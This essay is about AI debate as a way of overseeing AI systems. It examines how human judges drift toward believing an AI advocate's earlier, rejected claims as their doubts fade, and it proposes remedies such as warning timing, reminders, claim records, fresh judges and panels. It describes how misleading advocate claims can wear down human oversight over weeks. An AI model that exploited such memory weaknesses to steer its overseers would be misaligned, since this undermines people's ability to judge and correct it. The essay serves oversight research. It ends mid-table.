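Suppose that on the first day, average belief in the claim is 40 out of 100 with no debate, 60 after a debate without a warning and 42 after a debate with one. The warning has removed 90 per cent of the debate's influence on belief in the claim. Five weeks later the figures are 40, 50 and 46, so the warning now removes only 40 per cent, and this fall in the share removed is drift.

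Without these comparison groups, an argument's ordinary loss of influence can hide the fading of a warning, as it could have in the experiments on AI persuasion.

#### What to ask, and in what order

The test after five weeks should begin with a new debate on a related question, because that is how an old claim would affect a judge at work. Judges would give a verdict and then rate how likely various statements are to be true, including the planted claim. Researchers would then ask whether judges recognise the claim and remember where it came from, and finally whether they remember any reason to doubt it. Asking about the source earlier could remind judges to discount the claim.

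Belief, item memory and source memory need separate measures because they can change independently. The jurors who waited two days remembered sources less well but did not change their ratings of guilt. In their chatbot experiment, Zindulka and colleagues estimated that participants remembered the source of a sentence much more often than the source of an idea, even though participants recognised ideas and sentences about equally well.

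The options for the source question should include each debater, the published evidence, the judge's own knowledge and "not in the debate". If researchers mixed in new claims, they could use a tree model to separate memory from guessing.

### How many judges?

Small effects need large groups. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations between two groups, with the usual 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, researchers need about this many people in each:

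people per group ≈ 15.7 ÷ *d*²

Detecting an effect of 0.25 takes about 250 people per group, and detecting one of 0.08 takes about 2,450. Testing the four versions of the debate at two times requires eight groups, so the totals are about 2,000 and 19,600 people. Recruiting 19,600 members of the public is possible, since one persuasion study in 2025 had nearly 77,000 participants, but recruiting that many doctors or AI researchers as judges is not realistic.

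Recent debate experiments have been far smaller. Carro and colleagues compared 92 debate judges with 80 consultancy judges, which is enough to reliably detect only differences above about 0.43 standard deviations. They planned for a medium effect of 0.25 on a different scale, equivalent to a difference of about 0.5 standard deviations between two equally sized groups.

Showing an absolute sleeper effect takes even more people, because belief has to rise more among warned judges than among people who read no debate. If researchers test each person only once, detecting a difference of 0.25 between the two rises takes about 500 people in each of four groups. Testing the same people at both times takes fewer, because each person serves as their own comparison. In the sleeper-effect experiments, people's first and second ratings had an average correlation of 0.42, which would lower the requirement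 to about 290 people in each of two groups. But answering questions on the first day may help judges remember the claim or commit them to an opinion about it.

Researchers could also plant several claims for each judge and average the results, as long as the judges didn't notice the pattern. If each judge rated eight claims, and the ratings of any two had a correlation of 0.2, averaging would reduce the noise enough to lower the required sample from 2,450 people per group to about 740. The test would also be more like real oversight, where a judge sees many disputed claims.

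Some judges will not return after five weeks, so researchers have to recruit more than they need. If 70 per cent return, a delayed group of 250 requires about 360 recruits. Researchers should also check whether similar proportions return from each group. If warned judges who found the subject interesting were more likely to return, the warned group's beliefs might seem to rise only because the others had dropped out. When Hackenburg and colleagues followed up their contest between AI systems and human experts, return rates were similar for people who had talked to an AI and people who had talked to a human.

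### Telling source forgetting from other causes

If belief rises most among judges who have forgotten the source, forgetting may have caused the rise, or the stronger belief may have caused them to misremember the source. A judge who has come to believe that the patients moved away may guess that the claim came from the trial report, because it now seems like an established fact.

To help settle this, researchers could remind judges at random just before the verdict in week 5, telling some which system made the claim, repeating the objection to others and telling the rest nothing. If forgetting the source caused the rise in belief, telling judges the source should bring belief back down. The table shows how to read the main patterns.

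| Result after five weeks | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Belief has risen, mainly among judges who recognise the claim but not its source, and naming the source lowers it | Source forgetting |
| Belief has risen even though judges can name the source when asked, and naming it before the verdict lowers belief | The source no longer comes to mind with the claim |
| Belief has risen, and repeating the objection lowers it but naming the source does not | Judges have forgotten the objection, or it does not come to mind |
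| Belief has risen, and neither reminder lowers it | The doubt has lost its force, or the claim fills a gap in the judge's understanding |
| Source memory is worse, but the warning still removes the same share of the claim's influence | Harmless forgetting |
| Belief has risen just as much among people who read no debate | Something outside the experiment, such as news about the subject |

When neither reminder works, researchers could give some judges a well-supported alternative explanation, such as records showing that the patients left because of side effects. If those judges then believe the advocate's explanation much less, they had probably kept it because they had no other. This result would not be conclusive, because the records are also new evidence against the advocate's explanation.

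Repetition, by contrast, should have its largest effect on the first day. Researchers could check this by varying how often the claim appears in the transcript.

A test that found no rise would not rule one out. With 250 people per group, an observed difference of zero would be compatible with a true rise of up to about 0.18 standard deviations. If judges' beliefs vary as much as assumed earlier, that is between 4 and 5 percentage points of belief in the claim, and less than 2 points on the final answer in the drug example. A rise of that size would hardly matter for most single verdicts, but it could matter to a reviewer who combines dozens of claims. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* lists the question of how much systematic human error is acceptable among its unsolved problems, so developers would have to set that limit before calling any amount of drift safe.

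## When should a judge be warned, and how often?

If tests showed that judges drift further than developers can accept, changing the timing of warnings would be one of the easiest remedies to try. A protocol can warn the judge before, alongside or after a claim, and can repeat the warning days or weeks later. Sleeper-effect experiments suggest warning people before they see a claim, while a large experiment on news headlines found that warnings worked best after the headline. Both results can be right, partly because warnings about a speaker and warnings about a claim serve different purposes.

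### Before, beside or after the claim

In Kumkale and Albarracín's analysis, agreement with a message barely changed over time when the reason for doubt came first. It rose when the reason came last and people had thought about the message. Much of that comparison is between experiments with different topics and readers, and the experiments that varied only the order had mixed results. In a 2003 experiment by Kumkale and others, agreement rose by 0.47 standard deviations among people who learned last that the source was unreliable, and fell by 0.45 among people who learned it first. But in a 1971 experiment by Weber, agreement fell by 1.07 standard deviations when the source came last and by 0.68 when it came first. Kumkale and Albarracín class the larger fall as an outlier.

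Putting the source beside the message doesn't clearly prevent a rise in agreement. Hovland and Weiss printed the source on the same page in 1951, and agreement with distrusted messages still tended to increase. Naming the source more often might help. In Weber's second experiment, from 1972, the message named its unreliable source either twice or 22 times. After seven weeks, agreement had fallen by 0.76 among people who got 22 mentions and had hardly changed among those who got two. However, the group with 22 mentions also started with higher agreement, so it had further to fall, and other participants tested after three weeks showed no such difference. A debate transcript names the speaker at every turn, so judges may already get any benefit that repetition brings.

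*Timing matters when correcting fake news* (Brashier, Pennycook and colleagues, 2021) compared all three positions directly. In two nearly identical experiments, a total of 2,683 people read 18 true and 18 false headlines from social media and rated the accuracy of each from 1 to 4. A "true" or "false" tag appeared just before the headline, next to it, or just after the person rated it. A control group saw no tags. A week later, everyone rated the same headlines again without tags. The table compares each group with the control group.

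| Position of the tag | Belief in false headlines after a week | Headlines misclassified after a week |
|---|---|---|
| Before | +0.04 points (could be chance) | 6.6% more in one experiment, 5.7% fewer in the other |
| Beside | −0.08 points | 8.6% fewer |
| After | −0.12 points | 25.3% fewer |

Tags shown before a headline had no detectable effect on belief in false headlines. Tags shown beside or after the headline reduced that belief by about the same amount, and the difference between them could be chance. Tags shown after the headline did best overall because they also raised belief in true headlines much more than the other tags did. That is useful for oversight because a judge needs to remember which claims held up as well as which failed.

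Brashier and colleagues think the late tags worked as feedback. Participants had just committed to a rating, so they learned from the tag whether they had been right, and people remember surprising feedback well. The researchers expect the advantage to be smaller for people who scroll past headlines without judging them. In a debate, the judge could similarly rate an important claim before reading the opponent's objection to it.

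### How both findings could be right

Sleeper-effect experiments measure how far agreement rises between an early test and a late one. Brashier and her co-authors instead compared how accurate people were after a week. Participants who got late tags gave their first ratings before seeing them, so the experiment can't show how much force the tags lost during the week. A late warning can fade quickly and still leave people more accurate after seven days than an earlier warning does.

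Suppose that an early warning removes 40 per cent of a claim's influence and that this share stays constant. A late warning removes 90 per cent at first, but its share halves every two weeks. The late warning still removes 64 per cent after one week, but the two are equally effective after a little over two weeks, and by week 5 the late warning removes only 16 per cent. Pratkanis and colleagues' experiment on the four-day week fits this pattern, because their early note had a smaller effect at first but the effect lasted.

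Different rates of fading can't fully explain this, because the early tags on headlines had almost no effect that could last. The length of the message may also matter. Someone who expects a 1,000-word article to be wrong can argue with it while reading. A headline offers little to argue with, and Brashier and colleagues suggest that people who already know it is false may ignore it and so never store it in memory as false. An AI debater's whole case is more like the article, while the single sentence about the patients who moved away is closer to a headline.

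The warnings also differed in subject. Most early warnings in the sleeper-effect research were about the source, while the tags were verdicts on specific claims. In the waterworks experiment, information about a reporter's reliability changed people's beliefs only if they had it before reading the report. So a reasonable design would put doubts about the speaker first and doubts about particular claims after those claims, which is roughly the order of an ordinary debate.

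When someone knows in advance that a claim is doubtful, for instance if software has checked both sides' claims before the judge sees the transcript, they can warn the judge before or after the judge reads it. The experiments on headlines suggest giving the warning only after the judge has read and rated the claim. But by then the judge may have built the claim into their understanding of the case. If the claim explains an important fact, such as why patients left a trial, this could outweigh the benefit of feedback.

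### Doubting AI in general or a claim in particular

A warning that AI systems make mistakes takes little effort to write and can go at the top of every transcript. In *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025) tested whether such warnings protect people from a specific misleading text. They had ChatGPT write a one-sided, 529-word case for trickle-down economics, the view that tax cuts for companies and high earners eventually benefit everyone.

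The first of two experiments had 603 American participants. Before reading the article, some read a 174-word explanation of why AI-generated text can be biased or false. Others read the article and then saw ChatGPT's standard disclaimer that it can make mistakes. The explanation lowered people's general trust in AI-generated information, but the disclaimer had no detectable effect on it. Neither significantly reduced the article's influence on their answers about economic policy. In the second experiment, which brought the total to 1,223 participants, a correction of the article's content reduced its influence, but only the correction and the general explanation together eliminated it.

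So a judge could sincerely agree that AI debaters are unreliable and still believe what one of them wrote about the dropouts. This result seems to conflict with Orchinik and Rand's experiments, in which a short general warning cut AI persuasion roughly in half. But Spearing's explanation was about bias and error, while Orchinik and Rand warned of deliberate attempts to persuade. People may discount a speaker who has a motive to mislead more than one who just makes mistakes.

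Research on human sources gives this idea some support. *Don't believe them! Reducing misinformation influence through source discreditation* (Ecker, Prike and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2018 experiment in which Barnes and other psychologists attacked the credibility of scientists who had made misleading claims. Pointing to a conflict of interest or to faked data lowered belief in the claims as much as challenging the claims themselves. Calling the scientist sloppy had no effect. But other experiments in the review, including one on opponents of vaccination, found no benefit from attacking a source's honesty.

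Ecker and his co-authors ran their own test with 292 people, who read five invented news articles on subjects such as a new treatment for menopause symptoms. In some versions, a false claim went unchallenged. In others, a knowledgeable person corrected it, revealed that its source had a conflict of interest, or did both. After a one-minute puzzle, participants answered questions that measured how much they relied on the claim, from 0 to 10. The last column shows the share of a claim's influence that a warning removes, calculated with the formula.

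| What participants read | Average reliance on the claim | Share of its influence removed |
|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 6.87 | |
| The claim and the source's conflict of interest | 5.17 | 62% |
| The claim and a correction | 4.62 | 82% |
| The claim, a correction and the conflict of interest | 4.17 | 98% |
| No false claim | 4.11 | |

Discrediting the source reduced the claim's influence, correcting the claim reduced it more, and doing both removed almost all of it. An opponent in a debate could do both in two sentences by saying that the trial report gives no reason for the departures and that the other system would have offered a harmless reason in any case.

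A second experiment, with 564 people, compared the effects of a conflict of interest and a record of misleading statements. For a human source, the bad record removed about 70 per cent of the claim's influence and the conflict of interest about 56 per cent. For a media outlet, the two reduced the claim's influence by about the same amount. Ecker and colleagues had expected people to be more forgiving of an outlet's record, because outlets publish so much by so many authors. Judges might be similarly forgiving of a model that has taken part in thousands of debates.

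Attacks on the source are less useful in a debate than these figures suggest. When both debaters are copies of one model with assigned sides, a warning about either applies to both and doesn't help the judge choose between them. Ecker's team also measured only reliance on false claims, so a participant who rejected everything would have looked perfectly protected, but a judge who did so would reject the honest debater's evidence too. Both research teams tested people within minutes, so their results show which warnings work in the short term but not how long the protection lasts.

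### Reminders before the verdict

In 1953, Kelman and Hovland tested whether a reminder could restore a doubt that had faded. People received a message from a source they had reason to distrust, and some got a reminder of the source just before a delayed test of their opinions. Kumkale and Albarracín recalculated the results and found that agreement with the message fell by 0.21 standard deviations among people who got the reminder and rose by 0.11 among those who did not.

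This result is weak, although the experiment is famous. The 95 per cent intervals run from −0.56 to 0.14 with the reminder and from −0.19 to 0.41 without it, so neither change is clearly different from zero. The gap between the groups is 0.32, with an interval from about −0.14 to 0.78. Detecting a gap of that size reliably would take more than 150 people per group, and no group with a discounting cue in the meta-analysis had more than 80. The source also came before the message, and doubts seldom faded much in that order anyway. In the more recent experiments on sensational headlines, reminding people of the off-putting opening word did not stop belief from rising.

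Naming the source again may therefore not be enough. A judge who reads "an advocate made this claim" in week 5 also needs to recall why that mattered. Repeating the objection supplies the reason, but someone first has to work out which old claims bear on the new question. A careless search could also do harm by reviving claims the judge had completely forgotten.

### Reminders every few days

A specific correction can lose most of its effect within two weeks. Chae, Groeling and Song (2026), in *Time is the fire in which message effects burn*, ran two experiments with 6,983 people in total. In the first, participants read fact-checks of claims about American politicians and then rated the claims. Their beliefs became more accurate immediately, but most of the improvement had gone when they rated the claims again two weeks later. Coppock, Gross and colleagues (2022), in *Conceptual Replication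 of Four Key Findings about Factual Corrections and Misinformation*, also found that the effects of corrections faded in eight experiments during the 2020 American election campaign.

The second experiment by Chae and his co-authors used the misleading political claims that Donald Trump intended to cut Medicare and that Kamala Harris supported taking money away from the police. The researchers varied the delay before the test and sent some participants reminders, which asked them to keep thinking about whether the claims were accurate but didn't repeat the fact-check. According to *Lessons learned*, a summary for health communicators from Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, the effect of a fact-check weakened after about five to seven days, but people who got reminders were more likely to retain the correction for up to two weeks.

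If a question about accuracy can bring a correction back, people must still have it in memory. Yonsei Comm SSK's research summary, *Longitudinal dynamics of fact-checking and misinformation correction* (2026), says that people may not have forgotten the correction, which has only stopped being "top of mind". The dissociation account of the sleeper effect makes a similar claim about sources. Such a prompt probably stops working once people have forgotten the objection itself, which could easily have happened by week 5. The experiment followed people for two weeks, so it can't show when the prompt stops working.

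Reminders can continue for much longer than two weeks. *Sustaining Exposure to Fact-Checks* reports an experiment in which researchers sent people in South Africa fact-checks on WhatsApp every two weeks for six months. Participants absorbed much of the content and became better at recognising new misinformation, especially when the researchers paid them for their attention. Judges doing a paid job would have a similar incentive. But the participants kept receiving new fact-checks, so the result is better evidence for continued training than for repeating one old objection.

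General training seems to need refreshing as well. In *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation*, Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues studied inoculation, which prepares people for misleading arguments before they meet them. The researchers followed 11,759 Americans for about 30 days across five experiments, according to Faunalytics' *Memory Boosters Help Misinformation Inoculation Last Longer*. Participants read a text about climate science, played a game in which they spread fake news, or watched a video about emotional manipulation. Later exercises that strengthened memory of the training made the protection last longer. A briefing on how AI advocates select evidence would probably need similar refreshers.

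#### The cost of more frequent reminders

If a doubt loses half its strength every two weeks and each reminder fully restores it, weekly reminders keep it at about 71 per cent of its original strength or more. With a reminder every four weeks, it falls to 25 per cent just before each one. But a judge who rejects ten claims a week, and gets weekly reminders about each for five weeks, will eventually get 50 reminders a week. At 20 seconds each, they take about 17 minutes. That is manageable, although a judge who sees 50 near-identical prompts may stop reading them.

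Repeating a warning could also strengthen the wrong memory. *How Warnings about False Claims Become Recommendations* describes an experiment in which researchers told older adults, once or several times, that a claim was false. Those warned several times were better at remembering straight afterwards that the claim was false, but three days later they were more likely than those warned once to remember it as true. The researchers think the repetition had made the claim familiar, while people had forgotten the context in which they heard it.

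This result concerns older adults, and several later studies of corrections have found no such backfire, so it is no reason to avoid reminders altogether. But it does suggest wording them carefully. The reminder "False: the patients moved away" consists mostly of the claim, whereas "The trial report gives no reason for the departures" leaves the judge with something true even if they remember only part of it.

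### Asking where a belief came from

A protocol can also ask judges for the source of what they remember. In 1989, Lindsay and Johnson tested this kind of question on a standard problem in eyewitness research, in which people who read misleading details about a scene later report having seen them. Their participants looked at a picture and then read a text that mentioned things not in it. In an ordinary memory test, participants say only whether they saw each item in the picture. In the source-monitoring test, they had to say whether each item came from the picture, the text, both or neither. Asking for the source reduced the errors that the misleading text had caused.

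At least some source memory errors happen because people don't consider the source, even though they remember enough to identify it. In an ordinary memory test, people can easily accept an item that seems familiar. Asking about the source makes them look for the details that distinguish something they saw from something they read.

Warnings given just before a memory test can help for a similar reason. *Misinformation resistance in memory reports of one instance of a repeated event* cites many experiments in which warnings reduced the influence of misleading information, including warnings that its source was incompetent or untrustworthy. Telling participants the study's real purpose worked especially well. The equivalent for a judge would be to explain that they may remember arguments from earlier debates as facts, and to ask them to watch for this.

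Eyewitness researchers know which items to ask about, but whoever runs a protocol may not. In week 5, nobody knows that the judge believes the patients moved away. The judge would have to list every fact behind the verdict that is not in the current transcript and say whether each came from published evidence, an earlier debate, their own expertise or somewhere they can't recall, and they would leave out any belief they didn't notice using.

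Some of the judge's answers will also be wrong. Schacter's students were much better at remembering the occasion on which they heard a fact than at remembering who said it, so a judge may answer "Did this come from an earlier debate?" more accurately than "Which side said it?" The judge could then disregard anything from an earlier debate, or from a source the judge can't name, until someone checks it. This rule would sometimes exclude accurate information, so it suits cases where there is time to check before the verdict.

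Better source memory doesn't guarantee a better verdict. Xie (2026), in *Legal Evidence–Authority Dissociation in juror judgment*, reanalysed an experiment in which 275 mock jurors discussed a case with two computer-controlled jurors who introduced false details. The misinformation had a clearer effect on what participants attributed to the trial than on their beliefs about guilt. Xie points out that a warning could likewise improve people's memory for sources without changing their legal judgements.

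### Fitting the steps into a judge's work

The table lists steps a protocol could include, based on these findings. Participants in the experiments read headlines and articles, remembered scenes or acted as jurors, so the ratings in the last column don't show that any step works for judges overseeing AI systems.

| When | Step | Main cost | Strength of the support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the debate | Explain that each system may be defending an assigned answer and choosing its facts to suit | The judge may also discount true claims | Good on the same day; mixed over weeks |
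| During the debate | Name the speaker beside every statement | Almost none | Weak: one small comparison |
| After an important claim | Have the judge rate the claim, then show the objection or check | Extra time, and a possible false first impression | Good for headlines after a week; unknown for long arguments |
| In the objection | Say what is wrong with the claim and why the speaker would make it anyway | More to read | Good for invented news stories after a few minutes |
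| In the following weeks | Ask the judge to think again about whether the claim is accurate | About 17 minutes a week for ten new claims a week | Fairly good for political claims, up to two weeks |
| Before a later verdict | Ask where each outside fact came from | Several minutes per verdict | Good for eyewitness memory; doubtful for verdicts |
| Before a later verdict | Repeat the old objection | A search through earlier cases, which may revive forgotten claims | Weak: the 1953 reminder named only the source, and its effect could be chance |

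The last two steps should come in that order, because an old objection would give away the answer to the source question. For a judge who returns to the same subject after several weeks, the source question is probably the best step to try first, because it needs no schedule of reminders and comes when an old claim could change the verdict. It would not be enough for the judge in the drug trial if they traced the claim to an earlier debate but could not remember what the opponent had said about it.

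## Would written records, fresh judges or panels help?

A judge who can't recall the objection to an advocate's claim still has to decide whether to keep believing the claim. Philosophers disagree about whether keeping the belief is reasonable, but a written record would help the judge either way. Fresh judges work by keeping old claims from influencing the verdict, and panels by outvoting the members who remember those claims.

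### Keeping a belief after forgetting the reason to doubt it

Philosophers call a reason to doubt a belief a "defeater". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Memory* describes the problem of forgotten defeat, which is how to judge a belief when someone still holds it but has forgotten a defeater they once had.

In *Change in View* (1986), Gilbert Harman argued that people can't keep track of their reasons for everything they believe, and shouldn't try, because they would fill their minds with information they don't need. If people had to give up every belief whose grounds they had forgotten, they would have few left. Harman concluded that people should abandon a belief only when they come to believe that their reasons for it were no good. By that standard, a judge who has forgotten the objection may keep believing that the patients moved away.

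Alvin Goldman, who imagined the stranger in the blindfold, took the opposite view in 1999. Frise (2023), in *Epistemological Problems of Memory*, quotes another philosopher's summary of Goldman's position as "garbage in, garbage out". Sakuragi (2024), in *Successfully remembering a belief and the problem of forgotten evidence*, quotes both versions of Goldman's example. In the first, Sally reads in the *New York Times* that broccoli is good for her, and a year later she still believes it but has forgotten where she read it. Goldman considers her belief justified because she acquired it properly. In the second, she read it in the *National Enquirer*, a tabloid, and has also forgotten the source. Goldman denies that this belief is justified, because it never had a good basis.

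In *Memory and Epistemic Conservatism*, McGrath replies with his own example. You believe that Hannibal fought in the third Punic War because your six-year-old son told you. You had good reason to doubt him, but you have since forgotten that he was the source. McGrath thinks you are now rational to keep the belief, although it is false. You have forgotten how you learned most of the history you know, so from your present perspective you have no more reason to drop this belief than the rest.

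Dogramaci points out in *Forget and Forgive* that both answers are uncomfortable. If forgetting makes a bad belief reasonable, people can launder their beliefs as criminals launder money. If the belief remains unreasonable, they would have to give it up without knowing of any reason to. Dogramaci sides with McGrath. He argues that people criticise each other's beliefs to make testimony more trustworthy, and that criticism achieves nothing once the believer has lost track of the mistake. That argument is weaker for a judge, because the old transcript still exists and someone can point to the mistake.

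Feldman (1989), reviewing Harman's book, observes that people often gain a new reason for a belief after losing the original one. He could not say how he had learned that Mario Cuomo was governor of New York, but he knew that his beliefs about prominent politicians were usually right. He would not be justified in believing that next Sunday would be sunny if he had no forecast and no such general reason. A judge's beliefs about the drug may be more like the one about the weather. If most of what the judge has read about the drug came from advocates, the judge can't assume that such beliefs are usually right.

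Sakuragi suspects these cases are less common than they seem, because people who lose all their grounds for a belief usually lose the belief too. The claim about the dropouts could be an exception, since it explains something else the judge remembers.

### How a record restores the lost reason

A judge with a written record no longer has to settle this dispute. On Harman's view, the judge must believe that the grounds for a claim were bad before giving it up. An entry showing that only an advocate made the claim, without support, can give the judge that reason. If Goldman is right, the belief was never justified, and the judge can now find that out. For McGrath, what matters is the information the judge has now, and the record adds to it. Harman's worry about clutter doesn't apply, because the reasons are kept in a file instead of the judge's memory.

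Even a record that leaves out the reasons for a rejection is useful. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone who remembers having had a reason to doubt something, but not what the reason was, arguably still has a reason to doubt it. So a note with only the words "rejected in week 1" should make the judge more cautious.

A judge might read the entry and still believe the claim. *Rethinking the debriefing paradigm* (2012) discusses people who keep a belief after its original evidence has been undermined. It argues that Harman's theory does not excuse them, because they have a positive reason to think their grounds were bad.

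The judge should see the record before hearing new evidence, because new evidence won't fully correct an inflated starting point. Suppose the judge's belief in the advocate's claim has drifted from 0.15 to 0.30, and the judge then learns something that is twice as likely if the claim is false. Updating correctly on that evidence would lower the judge's belief to about 0.18. Without the drift, it would have fallen to about 0.08.

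A judge who now finds the advocate's claim obvious may also doubt the record of where it came from, rather than the claim. Dogramaci gives a similar example of a coffee addict who believes through wishful thinking that coffee is healthy. He may distrust anyone who tells him that wishful thinking produced the belief, because it seems obviously true to him and he thinks obviously true beliefs probably have sensible origins. An entry in the judge's own words, with a date and a link to the transcript, would be harder to dismiss.

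### What a claim record would contain

A claim record is a short entry about a disputed claim. The judge writes it during the debate or straight afterwards, while the reason for the verdict is still fresh. The entry for the drug trial might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The patients who dropped out left for reasons unrelated to the drug |
| Who made it | The system assigned to defend the drug, in week 1 |
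| What anyone checked | The trial report confirms that patients left, but nobody could check why |
| Verdict | No weight |
| Reason | The report gives no support for the claim, and the system would have made it either way |
| What would settle it | The patients' records |

The third row separates what the judge checked from what nobody could check. The verdict is "no weight" instead of "false" because nobody disproved the claim.

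Showing the entry at the right time is harder than writing it. In week 5 neither debater mentions the dropouts, so software that searched the new transcript for the old claim would find nothing. It would have to search by subject and show every entry about the same drug or trial. If the judge rejects ten claims a week and a fifth of them concern this drug, there will be ten entries about it after five weeks, which take just over three minutes to read at 20 seconds each. Unlike scheduled reminders, these entries take no time in weeks when the drug doesn't come up.

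### What jurors gain from taking notes

The closest evidence on whether such records work comes from mock juries. In *The Impact of Note Taking Style and Note Availability at Retrieval*, Thorley, Baxter and Lorek showed 130 people a 30-minute video of a real murder trial. Some took no notes, some had a blank pad, and some had a notebook with a heading for each witness and separate spaces for the prosecution and the defence. The researchers took the notes away from half of the note-takers before asking everyone to write down what they remembered. The table shows, in standard deviations, how much more correct information each group of note-takers recalled than the people who took no notes.

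| | Notes taken away | Notes available |
|---|---|---|
| Blank pad | +1.0 | +1.1 |
| Notebook with headings | +1.1 | +2.4 |

Writing notes helped people remember the trial even if they never saw the notes again. Having the notes available added a clear benefit only for people with the structured notebook. They had written down 26 per cent of the trial information, compared with 15 per cent for people with blank pads. The groups attended on different days of the week, so the assignment was not fully random, but the differences are large.

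The structured notebook also showed which witness each note came from, because the notes were written under headings that identified the witness. People with blank pads often wrote down facts without naming the witness, such as the testimony from two coroners that someone had rinsed the victim's hair before the autopsy. However, better recall did not lead to different verdicts, and everyone took the test on the day of the trial.

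Notes did not protect mock jurors from false claims they read later. In *Misinformation encountered during a simulated jury deliberation can distort jurors' memory* (Thorley, Beaton and colleagues, 2020), 124 students watched a video of a trial, and half were allowed to take notes and keep them throughout. The students then read a transcript of other jurors discussing the case. In one version, the jurors made six false statements that helped the prosecution, such as that a witness had described the defendant's bad temper. Students who read this version later attributed 31 per cent of the false statements to the trial, with or without notes, compared with 13 per cent among students who had not read them.

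The notes may have failed because they were incomplete. On average, students had written down only about five of the 12 true facts that later appeared in the test, so a fact from the trial had about a 57 per cent chance of being missing from the notes. If a student thought a statement was as likely as not to have come from the trial, failing to find it in the notes should have lowered that chance only from 50 to about 36 per cent. Thorley and colleagues suggest that when students could not find a statement in their notes, they may have assumed they had forgotten to write it down.

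A claim record avoids this problem because it has an entry for the doubtful claim, so the judge finds an explicit rejection and doesn't have to infer anything from a gap. But the record protects the judge only from claims that someone thought to enter, and the remark about the dropouts might have seemed too minor to record in week 1.

### Letting software keep track

Software can record who wrote something without relying on anyone's memory or diligence. Hoque, Shelton and colleagues (2023), in *The HaLLMark Effect*, built a text editor that highlights passages written by an AI in orange and passages influenced by one in green. A timeline below shows the writer's edits, the prompts and the AI's replies. A similar tool could mark the parts of a judge's written verdict that came from a debater. The green category would be especially useful, because people easily mistake an AI's idea for their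 own once they have reworded it.

*Visualization for Human-Centered AI Tools* (2024) reports that writers thought HaLLMark would help them be open with others about their use of AI. This doesn't show that it helps them remember. Zindulka and colleagues note that HaLLMark's designers were concerned with accountability, ownership and outside policies, and did not discuss memory. Still, in the University of Bayreuth's *Bayreuth Study Reveals Memory Gaps Regarding AI-Generated Content* (2026), Zindulka recommends documenting from the outset how people create a text instead of asking them later.

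A log of this kind can supply the claim, the speaker and the date, but not the judge's reason for rejecting the claim, which is the part most worth keeping.

### How a record could fail

A written record can fail simply because nobody reads it. British jurors may take notes but cannot review them before the verdict, according to the University of Liverpool's *Taking notes boosts memory of jurors, new study finds*. But *Note Taking and Note Reviewing Enhance Jurors' Recall of Trial Information* (Thorley, 2016) found that taking notes and reviewing them both improved recall. A protocol could require judges to open the relevant entries before they vote, although a judge can click through them without thinking.

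Summarising a record can also remove the source of a claim. A reviewer who condenses 50 entries into a page for a safety assessment may write that the dropouts in the trial "were reportedly unrelated to the drug". The next reader can't tell that "reportedly" refers to an advocate arguing for one side. A reviewer would be less likely to omit the speaker and the verdict if they were in the same sentence as the claim.

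If an AI wrote the entries, the judge would have to trust its account of which claims mattered and why they failed, and if the AI was a copy of the debaters, it could have the same blind spots. The judge would also lose the benefit of writing, which helped the mock jurors even after the researchers had taken their notes away. Developers will still be tempted to use an AI because it is faster. A reasonable compromise is for software to copy the claim word for word from the transcript, for the judge to write the reason, and for both debaters to have a chance to object to the entry.

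Even an accurate record can preserve a bad verdict. If the patients really did move away, the judge's doubt about the drug was excessive. Without a record that doubt might gradually fade, but with one the judge would renew it every time the drug came up. The record has a row on what would settle the question so that the judge knows when to reopen it.

### Replacing the judge

Fresh judges haven't heard the earlier debates, so claims from those debates can't influence their verdicts. Using fresh judges also avoids a problem that written records may not fix, which is that a returning judge can remember doubting a claim but no longer give that doubt any weight. Experimenters already take this precaution when they have each participant judge only one debate. The experiments did not compare fresh judges with returning ones, however, so the case for using fresh judges in regular oversight rests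 on reasoning.

Using a fresh judge for each debate can take much more time. Suppose a judge needs three hours to learn the background to a drug and half an hour for each debate. One judge can handle ten debates about the drug in eight hours, but ten fresh judges need 35 hours in total. Fresh judges would also lack the knowledge that a judge builds up over many cases, and might miss a flaw that an experienced judge would notice. Knowledge of the topic also has a drawback, though, because people who had it showed larger sleeper effects.

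Assigning linked questions to different people would preserve some of that expertise. One cardiologist could judge whether the trial shows that the drug is safe, and another whether doctors should prescribe it for longer. Both know the field, but the second has never heard the first advocate's story about the dropouts. Someone has to notice the link in advance. Claim records would make this easier, since software could avoid assigning a question to anyone with an entry about the same trial. The method also requires many specialists, because a trial that comes up in ten debates needs a different one each time.

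The second cardiologist may need to know what the first one decided, and the handover could pass on the claim the arrangement was meant to keep out. The students in the deliberation experiment picked up false statements by reading what other people had said about a trial. A handover note should therefore follow the same format as a claim record, or leave out rejected claims that are irrelevant to the new question.

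Developers could also use fresh judges to check experienced ones, for example by giving one debate in ten to both a newcomer and the usual judge and comparing their verdicts. It would be a warning sign if experienced judges increasingly favoured answers that depended on claims they had once rejected. Disagreement alone would not reveal drift, because the newcomer may just know less.

### When a panel outvotes the error

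If three judges are each wrong 30 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong 21.6 per cent of the time (3 × 0.3² − 2 × 0.3³ = 0.216). But if all three heard the same misleading claim and go wrong in the same cases, the majority is wrong 30 per cent of the time, the same as a single judge.

Drift can make a panel worse even if its members still make their other mistakes independently. For example, a panel would do worse if hearing an earlier debate raised each judge's error rate on a later question from 30 to 40 per cent.

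| Panel members who heard the earlier debate | Chance of a wrong majority |
|---|---|
| None | 21.6% |
| One | 25.8% |
| All three | 35.2% |

Drift lowers a lone judge's accuracy by 10 percentage points. It lowers a three-person panel's accuracy by 4.2 points if one member heard the earlier debate, and by 13.6 points if all three did. Panels therefore help against drift only when their members have seen different material. An experienced judge could sit with two people who are new to the subject, so that the panel has some expertise and the newcomers can outvote the judge if he or she relies on a stale belief.

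Discussion can undo this advantage by giving everyone the same material. Thorley and colleagues cite earlier research in which jurors rarely corrected false statements made during deliberation. In their own experiment, students who attributed more of the false statements to the trial were more likely to vote guilty, but students who had read false statements voted guilty about as often as those who had read none. Nobody in the transcript challenged the statements, whereas real jurors sometimes remind each other to ignore information they should not use. The panels that Carro and colleagues studied became more confident after discussion but no more accurate. It is safest for judges to record their verdicts privately and then discuss them with the claim records open.

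### Comparing the designs

The table compares the designs. For a judge who must keep working on the same subject, a claim record is the most practical design to try first, and fresh judges are worth their cost mainly for a few important verdicts.

| Design | Route it blocks | Evidence | Main cost |
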